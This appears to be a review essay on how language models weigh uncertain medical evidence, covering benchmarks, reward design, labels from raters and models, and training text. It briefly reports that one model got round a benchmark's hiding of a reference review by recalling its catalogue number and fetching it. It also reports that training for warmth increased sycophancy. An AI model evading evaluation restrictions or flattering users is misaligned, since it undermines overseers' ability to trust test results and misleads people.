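Part of that link may reflect how rarely models choose "uncertain effect". Every model did poorly when that was the correct answer, and on average they missed it more often than any other. Even the better models seldom chose it, and they often confused it with "no difference".

Suppose a model is right on 10 per cent of questions whose correct answer is "uncertain effect" and on 70 per cent of all other questions, whatever the certainty of the evidence. If "uncertain effect" is never correct for high-certainty evidence but is correct for half the questions with very low certainty, the model will score 70 per cent on the high-certainty questions and 40 per cent on the very low-certainty ones, a 30-point gap caused entirely by its reluctance to give one answer. A researcher could find out how much of the real gap has this cause by leaving out the "uncertain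 effect" questions and checking whether accuracy still rises with certainty.

A chatbot that never answers "uncertain" will mislead someone asking about magnesium, whether it can't detect missing data in a trial or just doesn't express doubt. The distinction matters more for the argument about training text, because a developer could train a model to express doubt without changing the corpus, while an inability to detect missing data is a deeper problem.

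MedEvidence's answer key may also make the models look somewhat worse at this than they are. If the reviewers wrote that a treatment "may reduce" an outcome, their usual phrase for low-certainty evidence, the reference answer was "lower", and a model that answered "uncertain effect" was marked wrong. If they wrote "no significant difference", the reference answer was "no difference", although a small trial can miss a real effect. A model's score therefore depended partly on matching the reviewers' cutoffs between these categories.

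Polzak and colleagues also tried telling models to act as Cochrane authors, summarise each study's design and grade its evidence. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence. Five of the weakest models improved, but several of the best got worse, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20 per cent.

### Changing the name of the treatment

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the renaming test from the first section on the 203 MedEvidence questions whose answer was "higher", "lower" or "no difference". They replaced the treatment, in both the question and the trials, with a made-up word such as "blirbex", an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison or illegal drug. They put the resulting 809 questions to nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

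Without the trials, the models answered "uncertain" more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones. With the trials in the prompt, they mostly gave the answer that had been correct for the original treatment, whether the new name was blirbex or mustard gas. A sceptical prompt did little to change this, and even then no model's average rate of "uncertain" answers was more than 13 percentage points higher for the altered treatments than for the real ones. One model reasoned that a SIM card might be a flat, absorbable surgical material. When the trials concerned poisons, up to 80 per cent of the models' written reasoning contained no mention of anything odd.

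These results suggest that what a model has learned about a treatment has little effect on its answer once it is given trials to read. Training text is therefore a less likely cause of errors in chatbots that search for studies before answering, though it may still cause errors in those that answer from memory. The results also suggest that the models took the trials at face value. This is reasonable for blirbex, since a real new drug would also have an unfamiliar name. It is harder to defend for mustard gas, although a model may have treated a question that begins "Given these studies" as a reading comprehension exercise. Mo and colleagues don't claim to know when a model should stop trusting the text in its prompt.

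Two remedies made two small models slightly more cautious, but the models still tended to follow the trials they were shown. In one remedy, a separate model flagged implausible evidence. In the other, the model answered from memory and then saw its answer beside the trials.

Mo and colleagues left out an important case by dropping every question where the evidence was uncertain or insufficient, so their trials supported a clear conclusion. Nobody seems to have checked whether models overrate small, flawed trials more when the treatment is a popular supplement than when it is blirbex.

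*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) compared models' conclusions with those of 81 published meta-analyses. The models did much better when given studies to read than when working from memory, but none recognised and rejected studies containing factual errors. They used those errors to reach coherent but false conclusions.

### What newer models do with a search engine

The models in MedEvidence date from 2025 or earlier. The closest test with current models is SciConBench, which Jung, Diniz and colleagues built from more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews for *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026). A model must find the studies itself and write a paragraph-long conclusion. Another model splits the paragraph into single statements and checks each against the review. The final score, called F1, runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the review supports most of the paragraph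 and the paragraph covers most of the reviewers' conclusion.

Jung and colleagues tested each model on 268 recent Cochrane reviews, except Kimi K3, which they tested on 100 of them. They tested the models from memory, with open web search, and with search that hid the relevant review and anything that appeared after it.

| Model | Memory only | Open search | Search with the review hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
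| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.316 | 0.445 | 0.326 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.298 | 0.469 | 0.320 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.311 | 0.338 | 0.308 |

When the review was hidden, most models did about as well with search as they had from memory, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse. Most of the benefit of open search came from finding the review, in which experts had already weighed the studies. DeepSeek V4 Pro recalled a review's catalogue number from training and used it to fetch the hidden article from a database, until the researchers blocked this method.

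In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 on 185 newer reviews with the originals hidden, compared with 0.337 for the best system in the first round. Six other recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored between 0.299 and 0.324.

A true statement counts against a model if the review doesn't contain it, and long answers contain many such statements, so these scores don't mean that most of what the models write is false. The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95 when the researchers submitted them, but an expert who reviewed the same studies independently would surely score lower, and nobody has measured how much lower.

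The errors resemble those in MedEvidence. Jung and colleagues read 20 logs of models at work, and in 18 of them they found failures in combining the evidence. Models described "very uncertain" evidence as firmer than it was, or reported effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. Only six logs showed problems with finding or choosing sources.

Products that people already use have the same weakness. The researchers put the 268 questions to Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, without hiding anything. Its answer contradicted the Cochrane review at least once in 56.3 per cent of cases. The average answer contained about 17 statements, roughly one of which contradicted the review. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, did better overall but contradicted the review at least once in 50.8 per cent of its answers.

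SciConBench found little evidence that scores differ much between medical fields. For 18 of 22 combinations of model and search setting, the field explained less than 6 per cent of the variation in scores. The large gap between nutrition and vaccines in Tiller's audit may therefore reflect the questions, the marking or the popular text more than how well models combine studies in each field. But only ten of SciConBench's 268 reviews concerned nutrition, digestion or lifestyle, too few to settle the matter. MedEvidence found larger differences between fields, with average accuracy of 28 per cent in psychology and neurology and 63 per cent in cancer and blood disorders.

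### Can models grade evidence when asked?

Some results are more favourable. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models and specialists assessed research papers on microbes that may cause cancer. The models rated the strength of the evidence much as the specialists did, though GPT-5 was slightly stricter and two Gemini models were slightly more lenient. GPT-5 caught only one of four errors that a human evaluator had noticed in how results were presented, but it found three that the evaluator had missed. Current models may therefore be fairly good at appraising a single paper when asked, but worse at applying that judgement when answering a different question.

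Models do very badly when they have to grade the evidence for a claim without seeing any studies. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* tested 22 open models on rating the evidence behind one-sentence claims as high, moderate, low or very low. Their median accuracy was 22 per cent, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A simple classifier that used the models' internal activity reached 47 per cent, mostly by picking up on wording. The task may be unfair, though. Most of the claims reported a single trial's finding, and the correct grade came from an automatic score of that trial's quality, so a specialist who saw only the sentence might do little better.

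Prompts that ask for caution seem to work better on newer models. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 300 versions of medical cases. Each model answered every version under an ordinary prompt and under one that told it to consider whether it had enough evidence to answer. Across the four models, the share of dangerously overconfident replies fell from 49.3 per cent with the ordinary prompt to 24.7 per cent with the other. The size of the gain depended on which model judged the replies, and some models became less helpful. Many of the cases also lacked important facts about the patient, which is a different problem from weak research, so a model that learns to ask for a missing test result might still overrate three small trials of magnesium.

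*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which large models tended to give a wrong answer rather than decline to answer when the supplied text was insufficient.

### Web pages that contradict each other

A chatbot that searches the web to answer a health question will probably find articles and shop pages as well as trials, and they may disagree. For *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) collected 920 pairs of web pages that gave opposite answers to 81 yes-or-no questions, such as whether mobile phones cause cancer. Experts supplied the correct answers and the scientific evidence for them. The researchers gave each model no page, the correct page, the incorrect page, or both pages in either order. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

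| Model | No page | Correct page | Incorrect page | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

The correct answer was "no" in 73.5 per cent of cases, so Llama 3.1 8B would have done better with two conflicting pages by always answering "no". Meditron3-8B, a version of the same model with further medical training, did much better, unlike most of the medical models in MedEvidence.

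A single incorrect page lowered every model's accuracy, but the prompt told the models to answer from the text provided, so this result overstates how easily they are misled. Supplying a correct page as well was a better test. GPT-4o was right 94.5 per cent of the time if the correct page came first and 81.1 per cent if it came second. The order was unrelated to which page was true, so a model that judged the pages on their merits would score the same both times. The ranking of results in a real search could affect the answer in the same way.

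A page can also give the correct answer without being credible. One question in the dataset is whether coffee can help people lose weight. The "correct" page recommends green coffee for weight loss, and the "incorrect" one says "Of Course Not!". The evidence is a meta-analysis that found caffeine "might" reduce weight. A reader could reasonably distrust both pages, and the best answer would be qualified, but the test accepts only yes or no.

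### Relevance, style and credibility

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein tested what makes one web page more persuasive to a model than another. They gave models real pages on both sides of controversial questions, then altered features of the text. Models at the time relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features that people care about, such as scientific references and a neutral tone.

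Later studies complicate this. Mo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Peng and colleagues in which misinformation misled models more when it was written in the objective, formal style of a scientific reference. They also cite Xie and colleagues, who found that models readily accept false evidence that is coherent and convincing. These findings differ on whether style matters, but none shows models checking who wrote a page or how the writer knows what they claim.

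Supplement sellers can make their pages both relevant to a search and scholarly in style. A shop page titled "Does magnesium help you sleep?" matches the question almost word for word, more closely than a review titled "Oral magnesium supplementation for insomnia in older adults" does. The seller can also write formally and list a dozen references. In 2023, Copilot often cited blogs and manufacturers, as one would expect if it chose pages for relevance.

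Newer systems may choose their sources better. In the logs from SciConBench, the models failed to combine evidence three times as often as they had problems finding or selecting it. But Jung and colleagues had told the models to prefer peer-reviewed work, and a member of the public asking about magnesium probably wouldn't include that instruction.

### Abstracts that overstate certainty

A model that reads only scientific papers may still get an overconfident version of their findings, because paywalls often limit it to the abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used an open model from OpenAI to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly each part of about 14,000 articles from eight journals stated the main result. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion section, where authors usually explain their doubts.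 In some of those six, including *Healthcare*, it was strongest in the abstract. The sections differed little in the humanities and social science journals.

All the journals in the study belong to one publisher, and no human readers checked the ratings. Thelwall argues that the lack of human checks doesn't matter, because the question is how a model that will pass on a claim rates its strength. The study also didn't test whether a model gives more confident answers after reading only abstracts.

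MedEvidence partly tests whether full articles help. The best models usually did better with them, and DeepSeek R1 gained 4.8 percentage points. Many of the weakest did better with abstracts alone, apparently because they handled long documents poorly. Full text therefore helps only if a model can find the doubts in it and take them into account. All 24 models failed the question about Covid-19 testing in schools, even though the full text was available.

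### A curated library

A developer can avoid much of this by choosing the sources in advance. Parameswaran and colleagues collected about 15,000 words of text from the American Heart Association's 2021 dietary guidelines and pages on its website. For each question, a program found the five most relevant passages and gave them to Llama 3, an open model from Meta. They compared this system with Llama 3 alone, GPT-4o, and Perplexity, which searches the open web. Each system answered each of 30 questions about diet and heart disease three times.

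Expert reviewers scored each answer as appropriate (1) or not (0). Llama 3 with the library averaged 0.83, compared with 0.48 for Llama 3 alone, 0.55 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for Perplexity. The reviewers found no potentially harmful answers from Llama 3 with the library. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, Llama 3 alone averaged 0.53, GPT-4o 0.26 and Perplexity 0.23, though the differences between Llama 3 with the library and the last two could be due to chance. When asked for heart-healthy snacks high in protein, Perplexity cited eight local listings on Yelp, a runner's blog and three commercial sites.

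The comparison favours the system with the library, because answers were marked against the same guidelines that the library contained. The library covered 28 of the 30 questions, and some "harmful" answers departed from the guidelines in ways that might hurt particular patients, such as advising everyone to eat one egg a day. The score for "guideline adherence", on which the system with the library did best of all, measured only whether an answer cited a guideline with a working link. That system also invented at least one web address, and its answers were harder to read. Still, the study shows that an older model can give sound advice if somebody supplies the right text.

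A library of this kind works because experts have already weighed the studies, so the model only has to find and explain the relevant passage, which is much easier than judging trials. This fits SciConBench, where most models did better when they could access the finished review.

Current models may gain less from being given studies or search results, because they already know many guidelines. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested ten models on Chinese medical material. The models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 out of 1 on knowledge of guidelines, but only between 0.182 and 0.447 on real laboratory cases. They were fairly good at identifying the important facts about a patient (0.770 on average) but poor at matching those facts with the right evidence (0.165), a problem that supplying better sources might not fix.

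Supplying the text is more useful when advice has changed since a model's training, but the model may not make full use of it. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) covers 1,709 revised recommendations and distinguishes recognising that a recommendation has changed from giving the new advice in full. In the main experiment, the small model Qwen3-4B showed a gap between the two even with all the evidence in the prompt. The researchers then repeated the test on 13 other models, including GPT-5.6.

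Where no guideline exists, a library can make a model decline to answer. Parameswaran and colleagues instructed their model to refer users to a dietitian or doctor if the retrieved passages did not contain the answer. This prevents some false claims, but someone who asks about magnesium and sleep learns nothing about the evidence. The developer could add a systematic review, such as the one by Mah and Pitre that graded the magnesium trials as low or very low in certainty. The model could then report that experts have reviewed the trials and can't conclude much from them. If nobody has reviewed the question, the library can hold only the individual trials, which the model must weigh itself.

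Where guidelines disagree, a chatbot's answer depends on which documents are in its library. The American Heart Association recommends low-fat or fat-free dairy, while the new US Dietary Guidelines recommend full-fat. Two chatbots could each follow their own library perfectly and give the same person opposite advice without mentioning the disagreement. A developer who put both documents in one library would need a model that can describe the dispute and the reasons for it. MedEvidence and HealthContradict can't measure how well a model does this, because each accepts only one answer per question.

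## Training for truthfulness when the right answer is uncertain

Post-training could correct what a model learned from lopsided text if developers could tell which of its answers were wrong. The argument's third premise is that developers can't do this on unsettled questions, because they lack reliable reference answers. How far that holds depends on where they get their labels (the judgments used to choose which answers to reward in training) and on how the reward scores answers that express doubt.

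### What different rewards favour

Suppose the evidence gives a claim about a supplement a 60 per cent chance of being true, meaning that about 60 of 100 claims with similar evidence would turn out to be true. If a developer gives the model one point whenever its "yes" or "no" matches the truth, the model will learn to answer "yes" every time. Always answering "yes" averages 0.6 points, whereas always answering "no" averages 0.4 and answering "yes" six times in ten averages 0.52. The model therefore learns to express more certainty than the evidence supports, even though every label is correct.

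The developer could instead ask the model for a probability, *p*, and set the reward at

1 − (*p* − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The squared part is called the Brier score. Stating 60 per cent earns 0.84 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false, an average of 0.76. Stating certainty earns either 1 or 0, an average of 0.60. If the real chance is *q*, the average reward is

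1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)².

The model's report affects only the last term, which disappears when *p* equals *q*. The model therefore scores best on average by reporting the real chance, which makes this a proper scoring rule. The rule also discourages needless hedging. On a claim that is 99 per cent likely to be true, a model averages 0.84 if it reports 60 per cent and 0.99 if it reports 99 per cent.

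This assumes that the outcome in the formula is the truth, but in practice it is the label. Suppose 80 per cent of raters believe the claim that has a 60 per cent chance of being true. The table shows what the same reward then favours.

| Source of the label | Report with the highest reward | Average reward for that report | Average reward for stating 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth, once known | 60% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
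| One rater chosen at random | 80% | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| The majority of raters | 100% | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The model becomes calibrated to its labellers, so a developer who checked its calibration against more of their labels would find nothing wrong. The average reward is also misleading because it is highest in the row where the model's report is furthest from the truth.

### Penalties for wrong answers

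Most tests don't ask for probabilities, so Kalai and colleagues propose a simpler change. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn zero, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with confidence *c* can then expect

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is above zero only if *c* is greater than *t*.

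At a confidence threshold of 50 per cent, a wrong answer loses one point, so a model that is 60 per cent confident gains 0.2 points on average by answering. At a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses nine points and the same model would lose 3 points on average, so it should say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75 per cent, but their formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, a model would gain points on average by answering once its confidence reached 67 per cent.

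Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues argue that the instructions should state the threshold, because otherwise no single policy is best and developers would argue over the right penalty. They also propose adding the penalty to the popular tests that developers already compete on, instead of creating a separate test of hallucination. Of ten such tests they reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the other gives at most partial credit. An auditor could then raise the threshold and check whether the model answers fewer questions and makes fewer mistakes.

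On magnesium, however, reporting how weak the evidence is would be a better reply than "I don't know". That reply is correct and should earn full marks, not zero. Kalai and colleagues concede that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" don't cover every kind of answer. Their penalty also depends on the answer key, as any score does. If the key has "yes" because most raters believe magnesium works, a model with high confidence that raters will say yes will answer "yes" at any threshold.

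### Raters, experts and official guidance

Ordinary raters can label answers well when most people know the right answer or can look it up reliably. But for questions about supplements, a rater who looks up the answer may find the same shop pages and blogs that skewed the training text, so post-training could strengthen the error it was meant to remove.

Experts are less likely to be misled by a shop page, and they can recognise a small or badly run trial. But a developer still has to combine their views. If seven of ten experts think a man who eats red meat daily should cut down, a majority label trains the model to report 100 per cent, and labels from individual experts train it to report 70 per cent. Neither figure is the probability that cutting down would improve the man's health. The developer can avoid this problem by asking the experts instead whether a reply accurately describes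 the state of the evidence. The HealthBench results on hedging suggest that such labels can be fairly consistent.

Official guidance is the easiest source of labels to use, because a program can compare a reply with a published recommendation. But the labels go out of date when the guidance changes, as US advice on protein has. A developer can make them last longer by rewarding replies that say where a recommendation comes from. For example, "The 2025–2030 guidelines recommend 1.2 to 1.6 grams of protein per kilogram" will still be true after the next edition.

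The companies' published policies give label writers some direction. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) says that, under the heading of honesty, a model should be truthful about what it "knows, does and is uncertain about". Models should also answer objectively by default, according to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular point of view, but a model should not adopt one because it guesses the user would like it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully meet the new rules.

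*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have, says Claude should base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even where that conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. This is close to the evidence standard described earlier. Anthropic uses the document in training, so the policy can influence labels directly.

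A grader can't tell from "objective" and "based on evidence" whether to follow GRADE or NutriGRADE on red meat. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related complaint in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. For unsettled health questions, worked examples of good replies on magnesium or red meat would probably help graders more than another general principle.

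### Agreement among models

A developer without human labels could put each question to several models and treat the most common answer as correct. This is cheap, and it would work well if the models made different mistakes. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 or earlier on 555 multiple-choice questions. The most common answer was right on 88.6 per cent of questions, whereas it would have been right on at least 96 per cent if the models' errors had been independent. It beat the average model, at 79 per cent, but not the best one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 95.3 per cent.

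The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.285. Nee and colleagues convert this into an equivalent number of independent models with the formula

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × correlation),

which gives 2.58 for their seven models. Adding more would hardly help. A hundred models with the same correlation would be worth 3.4 independent ones, and no number could be worth more than about 3.5.

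At least one of the seven models had the right answer on 99.8 per cent of questions, so the difficulty was knowing which model to trust. Nee and colleagues built a selector that gave more weight to models with a good record on similar subjects, and it was right on 96.2 per cent. But those records came from questions with known answers, which a developer doesn't have for supplements.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even stronger pattern, in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model alone.

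The evidence from forecasting is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But if an error is the forecast minus the outcome, even unrelated forecasters will have correlated errors, because their errors depend on the same outcome. If two people independently picked random probabilities around 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 points, for events that happen half the time, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.92. The comparison with humans is informative only if the human figures come from the same calculation on similar questions.

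Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a basic design. It measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, so shared correct answers did not count as similarity. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this result, because good models will give the same correct answer and the test will count it as a shared error.

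Letting models discuss a question before they vote does not guarantee a better answer. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that groups of some small open models confidently agreed on false claims, though the largest model had only 9 billion parameters.

Agreement is likely to be an especially poor label for claims about supplements, which none of these studies covers. The errors that models share will tend to be coherent ones repeated in their common training text. A developer who rewarded agreement would reinforce those errors and train away the scattered mistakes that do less harm.

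### Learning from later results

Events and experiments can supply labels that don't depend on what anyone believes. Forecasting questions are convenient because their answers become known on a set date. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested five models on 300 prediction-market questions that were resolved after the models' training data ended. The answer was "yes" for 40 per cent of the questions, so always forecasting a 40 per cent chance of "yes" would have given a Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227, and the other four models scored between 0.339 and 0.433.

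Those four may be better calibrated than their scores suggest. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50 per cent only once in 300 questions. Since it was right 65 per cent of the time, it must often have answered "no" and stated its confidence in that answer. The calculation would have treated a confident, correct "no" as a confident "yes".

A biology test from October 2026 gives clearer results and also shows what training can do. For *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) built EDB-Bio from published data on how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to survive, and which genetic variants go with which human traits. Each item states a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in a certain cell type. The model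 sees up to 16 results from related experiments and gives the probability that the hypothesis is true.

The researchers took each label from an experiment that tested the hypothesis directly, and they hid that experiment from the model. For the drug data, a hypothesis counts as supported if the hidden experiment found a large enough, statistically significant change in the predicted direction. The researchers chose items so that half the hypotheses in each field were supported. A forecaster who always said 50 per cent would have a Brier score of 0.25.

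Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not do significantly better than that, even when allowed to reason at length. Yet they could tell likely hypotheses from unlikely ones, an ability called discrimination. Given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 assigned the higher probability to the supported one about 75 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Their Brier scores were poor because their probabilities were badly calibrated and, on average, too low.

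This underconfidence may be partly reasonable. The researchers balanced the items because the original data were unbalanced, and a biologist who knows that most drugs don't affect most genes would also start with a low probability. When the researchers told the models to start from 50 per cent, calibration improved modestly but discrimination got worse.

Training worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model much smaller than the leading ones, on 32,000 items from each field. Two versions learned to state a probability, with the reward 1 − (*p* − outcome)². The third, a classifier, produced a number directly instead of writing one. All three had Brier scores below 0.25 in every field. The classifier had the best score, 0.177, and ranked a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one 82 per cent of the time. The versions trained with the reward were better calibrated.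 Their probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 3 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the classifier. After training, reasoning in writing before giving a probability did not improve the results further.

EDB-Bio also tests how much a model revises its estimate after each new result. All the models, including the leading ones, overreacted. When the untrained Qwen3 answered without reasoning, its revisions were about eight times larger than the outcomes justified. Training with the reward nearly removed the problem in the version that answered without reasoning, but the classifier still overreacted considerably, despite having the best overall score. All the models also gave too much weight to some indirect evidence. Popular websites contain almost nothing about these hypotheses, so the results support the rival explanation that models weigh evidence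 badly regardless of the balance of their training text.

Better probabilities helped with planning research. When the researchers combined the classifier with a formula for choosing the most informative experiment, the first experiment it chose reduced uncertainty about 2.5 times as much as the best choice by a model that picked one directly. When asked to choose an experiment without the formula, the trained model did no better than the others.

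### From biology to nutrition

Igoe and colleagues checked whether the training carries over to a new subject by training the classifier on two fields and testing it on the third. It kept 70 per cent of its advantage on the drug data but only 26 per cent on the genetic variants. Its calibration carried over, so its probabilities were still about the right size, but it lost discrimination and no longer ranked more likely hypotheses above less likely ones.

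A model trained this way might therefore learn to express suitable doubt about supplements in general without learning which supplements work. That would still be better than a flat "yes". But Igoe and colleagues point out that the calibration may have carried over only because half the hypotheses were true in all three fields. A model that had only learned to keep its probabilities near 50 per cent would look well calibrated in each.

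Supplement claims are probably not evenly split between true and false. In the Copilot study's answer key, physicians rated the supplement as effective for the condition in only 3 of 180 pairings. If the other two ratings are counted as false, a model that assigned every claim a 50 per cent chance of being true would have a Brier score of 0.25, while one that assigned 2 per cent would score about 0.016. To train a model for nutrition, a developer would need labelled nutrition claims with a realistic proportion of true and false ones, not just a model calibrated on other data.

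Such labels are scarce. A laboratory can test thousands of drugs and genes in the same way within weeks, but nobody has run thousands of comparable trials of supplements. The existing trials are also imperfect labels. Suppose the next trial of the claim with a 60 per cent chance of being true is small, so that it detects a real effect only half the time and reports a false one 5 per cent of the time. The chance of a positive result is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 32 per cent. A model rewarded for predicting the trial's result would learn to output 32 per cent, well below the 60 per cent chance that the supplement works.

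Publication bias would push the model in the opposite direction, because published trials look more positive than the full set of trials, as happened with antidepressants. A developer could reduce this bias by using only preregistered trials and counting results that appear in the registry but not in a journal.

Systematic reviews are a more practical source of labels. A developer could give a model the studies behind a review and reward it for predicting the reviewers' certainty grade as well as their conclusion. These are expert labels, with the weaknesses described above, but the reviewers follow published rules and explain their grades. The model would be rewarded for answering "very low certainty" when the reviewers gave that grade, which might overcome the reluctance to answer "uncertain" that Polzak and colleagues found. The grade also indicates how strong the evidence is, which a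 probability alone does not. A 60 per cent chance could rest on two weak trials or on twenty good ones that conflict, and a person deciding whether to wait for more research would want to know which.

Contested questions are harder to train on. For the health effects of red meat, no long trial is likely to provide an outcome to check answers against, and reviewers who use different systems to grade evidence will label the same answer differently. Training can still reward a model for describing the disagreement accurately, because both sides' positions are documented.

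The third premise therefore holds mainly for questions nobody has reviewed, and for training that relies on ordinary raters or agreement among models.

### Changing the training text

Developers could also act earlier, by changing the balance of text in pretraining. In the invented example from the first section, 80 of 100 passages on magnesium and sleep amounted to "yes". Suppose 12 of the 100 come from systematic reviews, hospitals and similar sources, and only 2 of these amount to "yes". If the developer counts each of the 12 passages ten times, the share of "yes" passages falls from 80 per cent to 47 per cent (98 out of 208). If the developer instead deletes the other 88, it falls to 17 per cent (2 out of 12).

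Deletion gives the better balance here, but a model that has never read a supplement advertisement may not recognise the claims that users have read in one, or understand the words they use. Twelve passages are also very little text, and a model that reads them repeatedly may memorise the wording without learning much about the evidence. Where no careful source has covered a supplement, there is nothing to give more weight to. Weighting would help most on questions where reliable text exists but popular text outnumbers it.

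The main objection is that weighting fixes today's consensus in place. If developers had built language models in 2001 and given extra weight to professional bodies, the models would have been even firmer in advising parents to keep peanuts from high-risk infants. Early papers that questioned the advice would have counted for less, and parents or doctors who relied on the models would have learned of the doubts later.

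This objection is serious, but an unweighted corpus isn't neutral either. It gives most influence to whoever publishes most, and for supplements that is often the people who sell them. The objection applies most strongly when a developer removes pages for disagreeing with current guidelines. A developer could instead favour text for its methods, for example registered trials and systematic reviews, whatever they conclude. Under that rule, the 2015 peanut trial would have gained weight as soon as it appeared, even while official advice contradicted it. Marking each document with its source and date would also help, since a model could then learn that a recommendation dates from 2000.

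Preferring some research methods over others isn't neutral in nutrition, though. A developer who follows GRADE will favour randomised trials over cohort studies, and so will take a side in the dispute over red meat, even without reviewing any text about it. It would be more cautious to give low weight to text that no side would defend, such as copied sales pages, and to leave the studies in their natural proportions.

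### Warmth and hedging

People judge a reply partly by its tone, so training a model to please them can change its accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, *Nature*, April 2026). They took real conversations, had the chatbots' replies rewritten in a friendlier style with the same content, and trained the models on the results. They then tested the models on trivia, medical exam questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

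The warmer models made more mistakes on all four tests. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical questions and 8.4 points on TruthfulQA, the test of misconceptions. Across all the tests, the increase in the main analysis was 7.4 points, lower than the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract. The gap widened to 11.9 points when users mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when they stated a wrong belief along with the question.

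Further training alone doesn't seem to explain the errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before. The warm models also didn't generally lose knowledge or skill, since most did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A summary from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of coughing to stop a heart attack, which most models call a hoax, but which a warmer model might begin by calling "an interesting response".

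The questions in the study had settled answers, so warmth can cause errors even where good labels exist. The effect could be larger for questions about magnesium, where a friendly "yes" contradicts no well-known fact and raters have less reason to mark it down. This is an inference, because the study did not test unsettled questions or train models on people's ratings. The models date from 2024, and newer training methods may separate tone from content better.

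Making a model stubborn would be a poor remedy. Nee and colleagues tested whether models kept a right answer when a user suggested a wrong one, and whether they changed a wrong answer when the user suggested the right one. GPT-4o mini abandoned 3.9 per cent of its right answers but corrected only 31.6 per cent of its wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku corrected nearly all its wrong answers but gave up 47.6 per cent of its right ones. A developer who measured only one of these behaviours would choose the model that did worse on the other.

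Training for caution can also go too far and produce vague replies like those Johnson and Gaissmaier found. A proper scoring rule penalises both overconfidence and needless hedging, but it applies to numerical probabilities, and chatbots usually express doubt in words.

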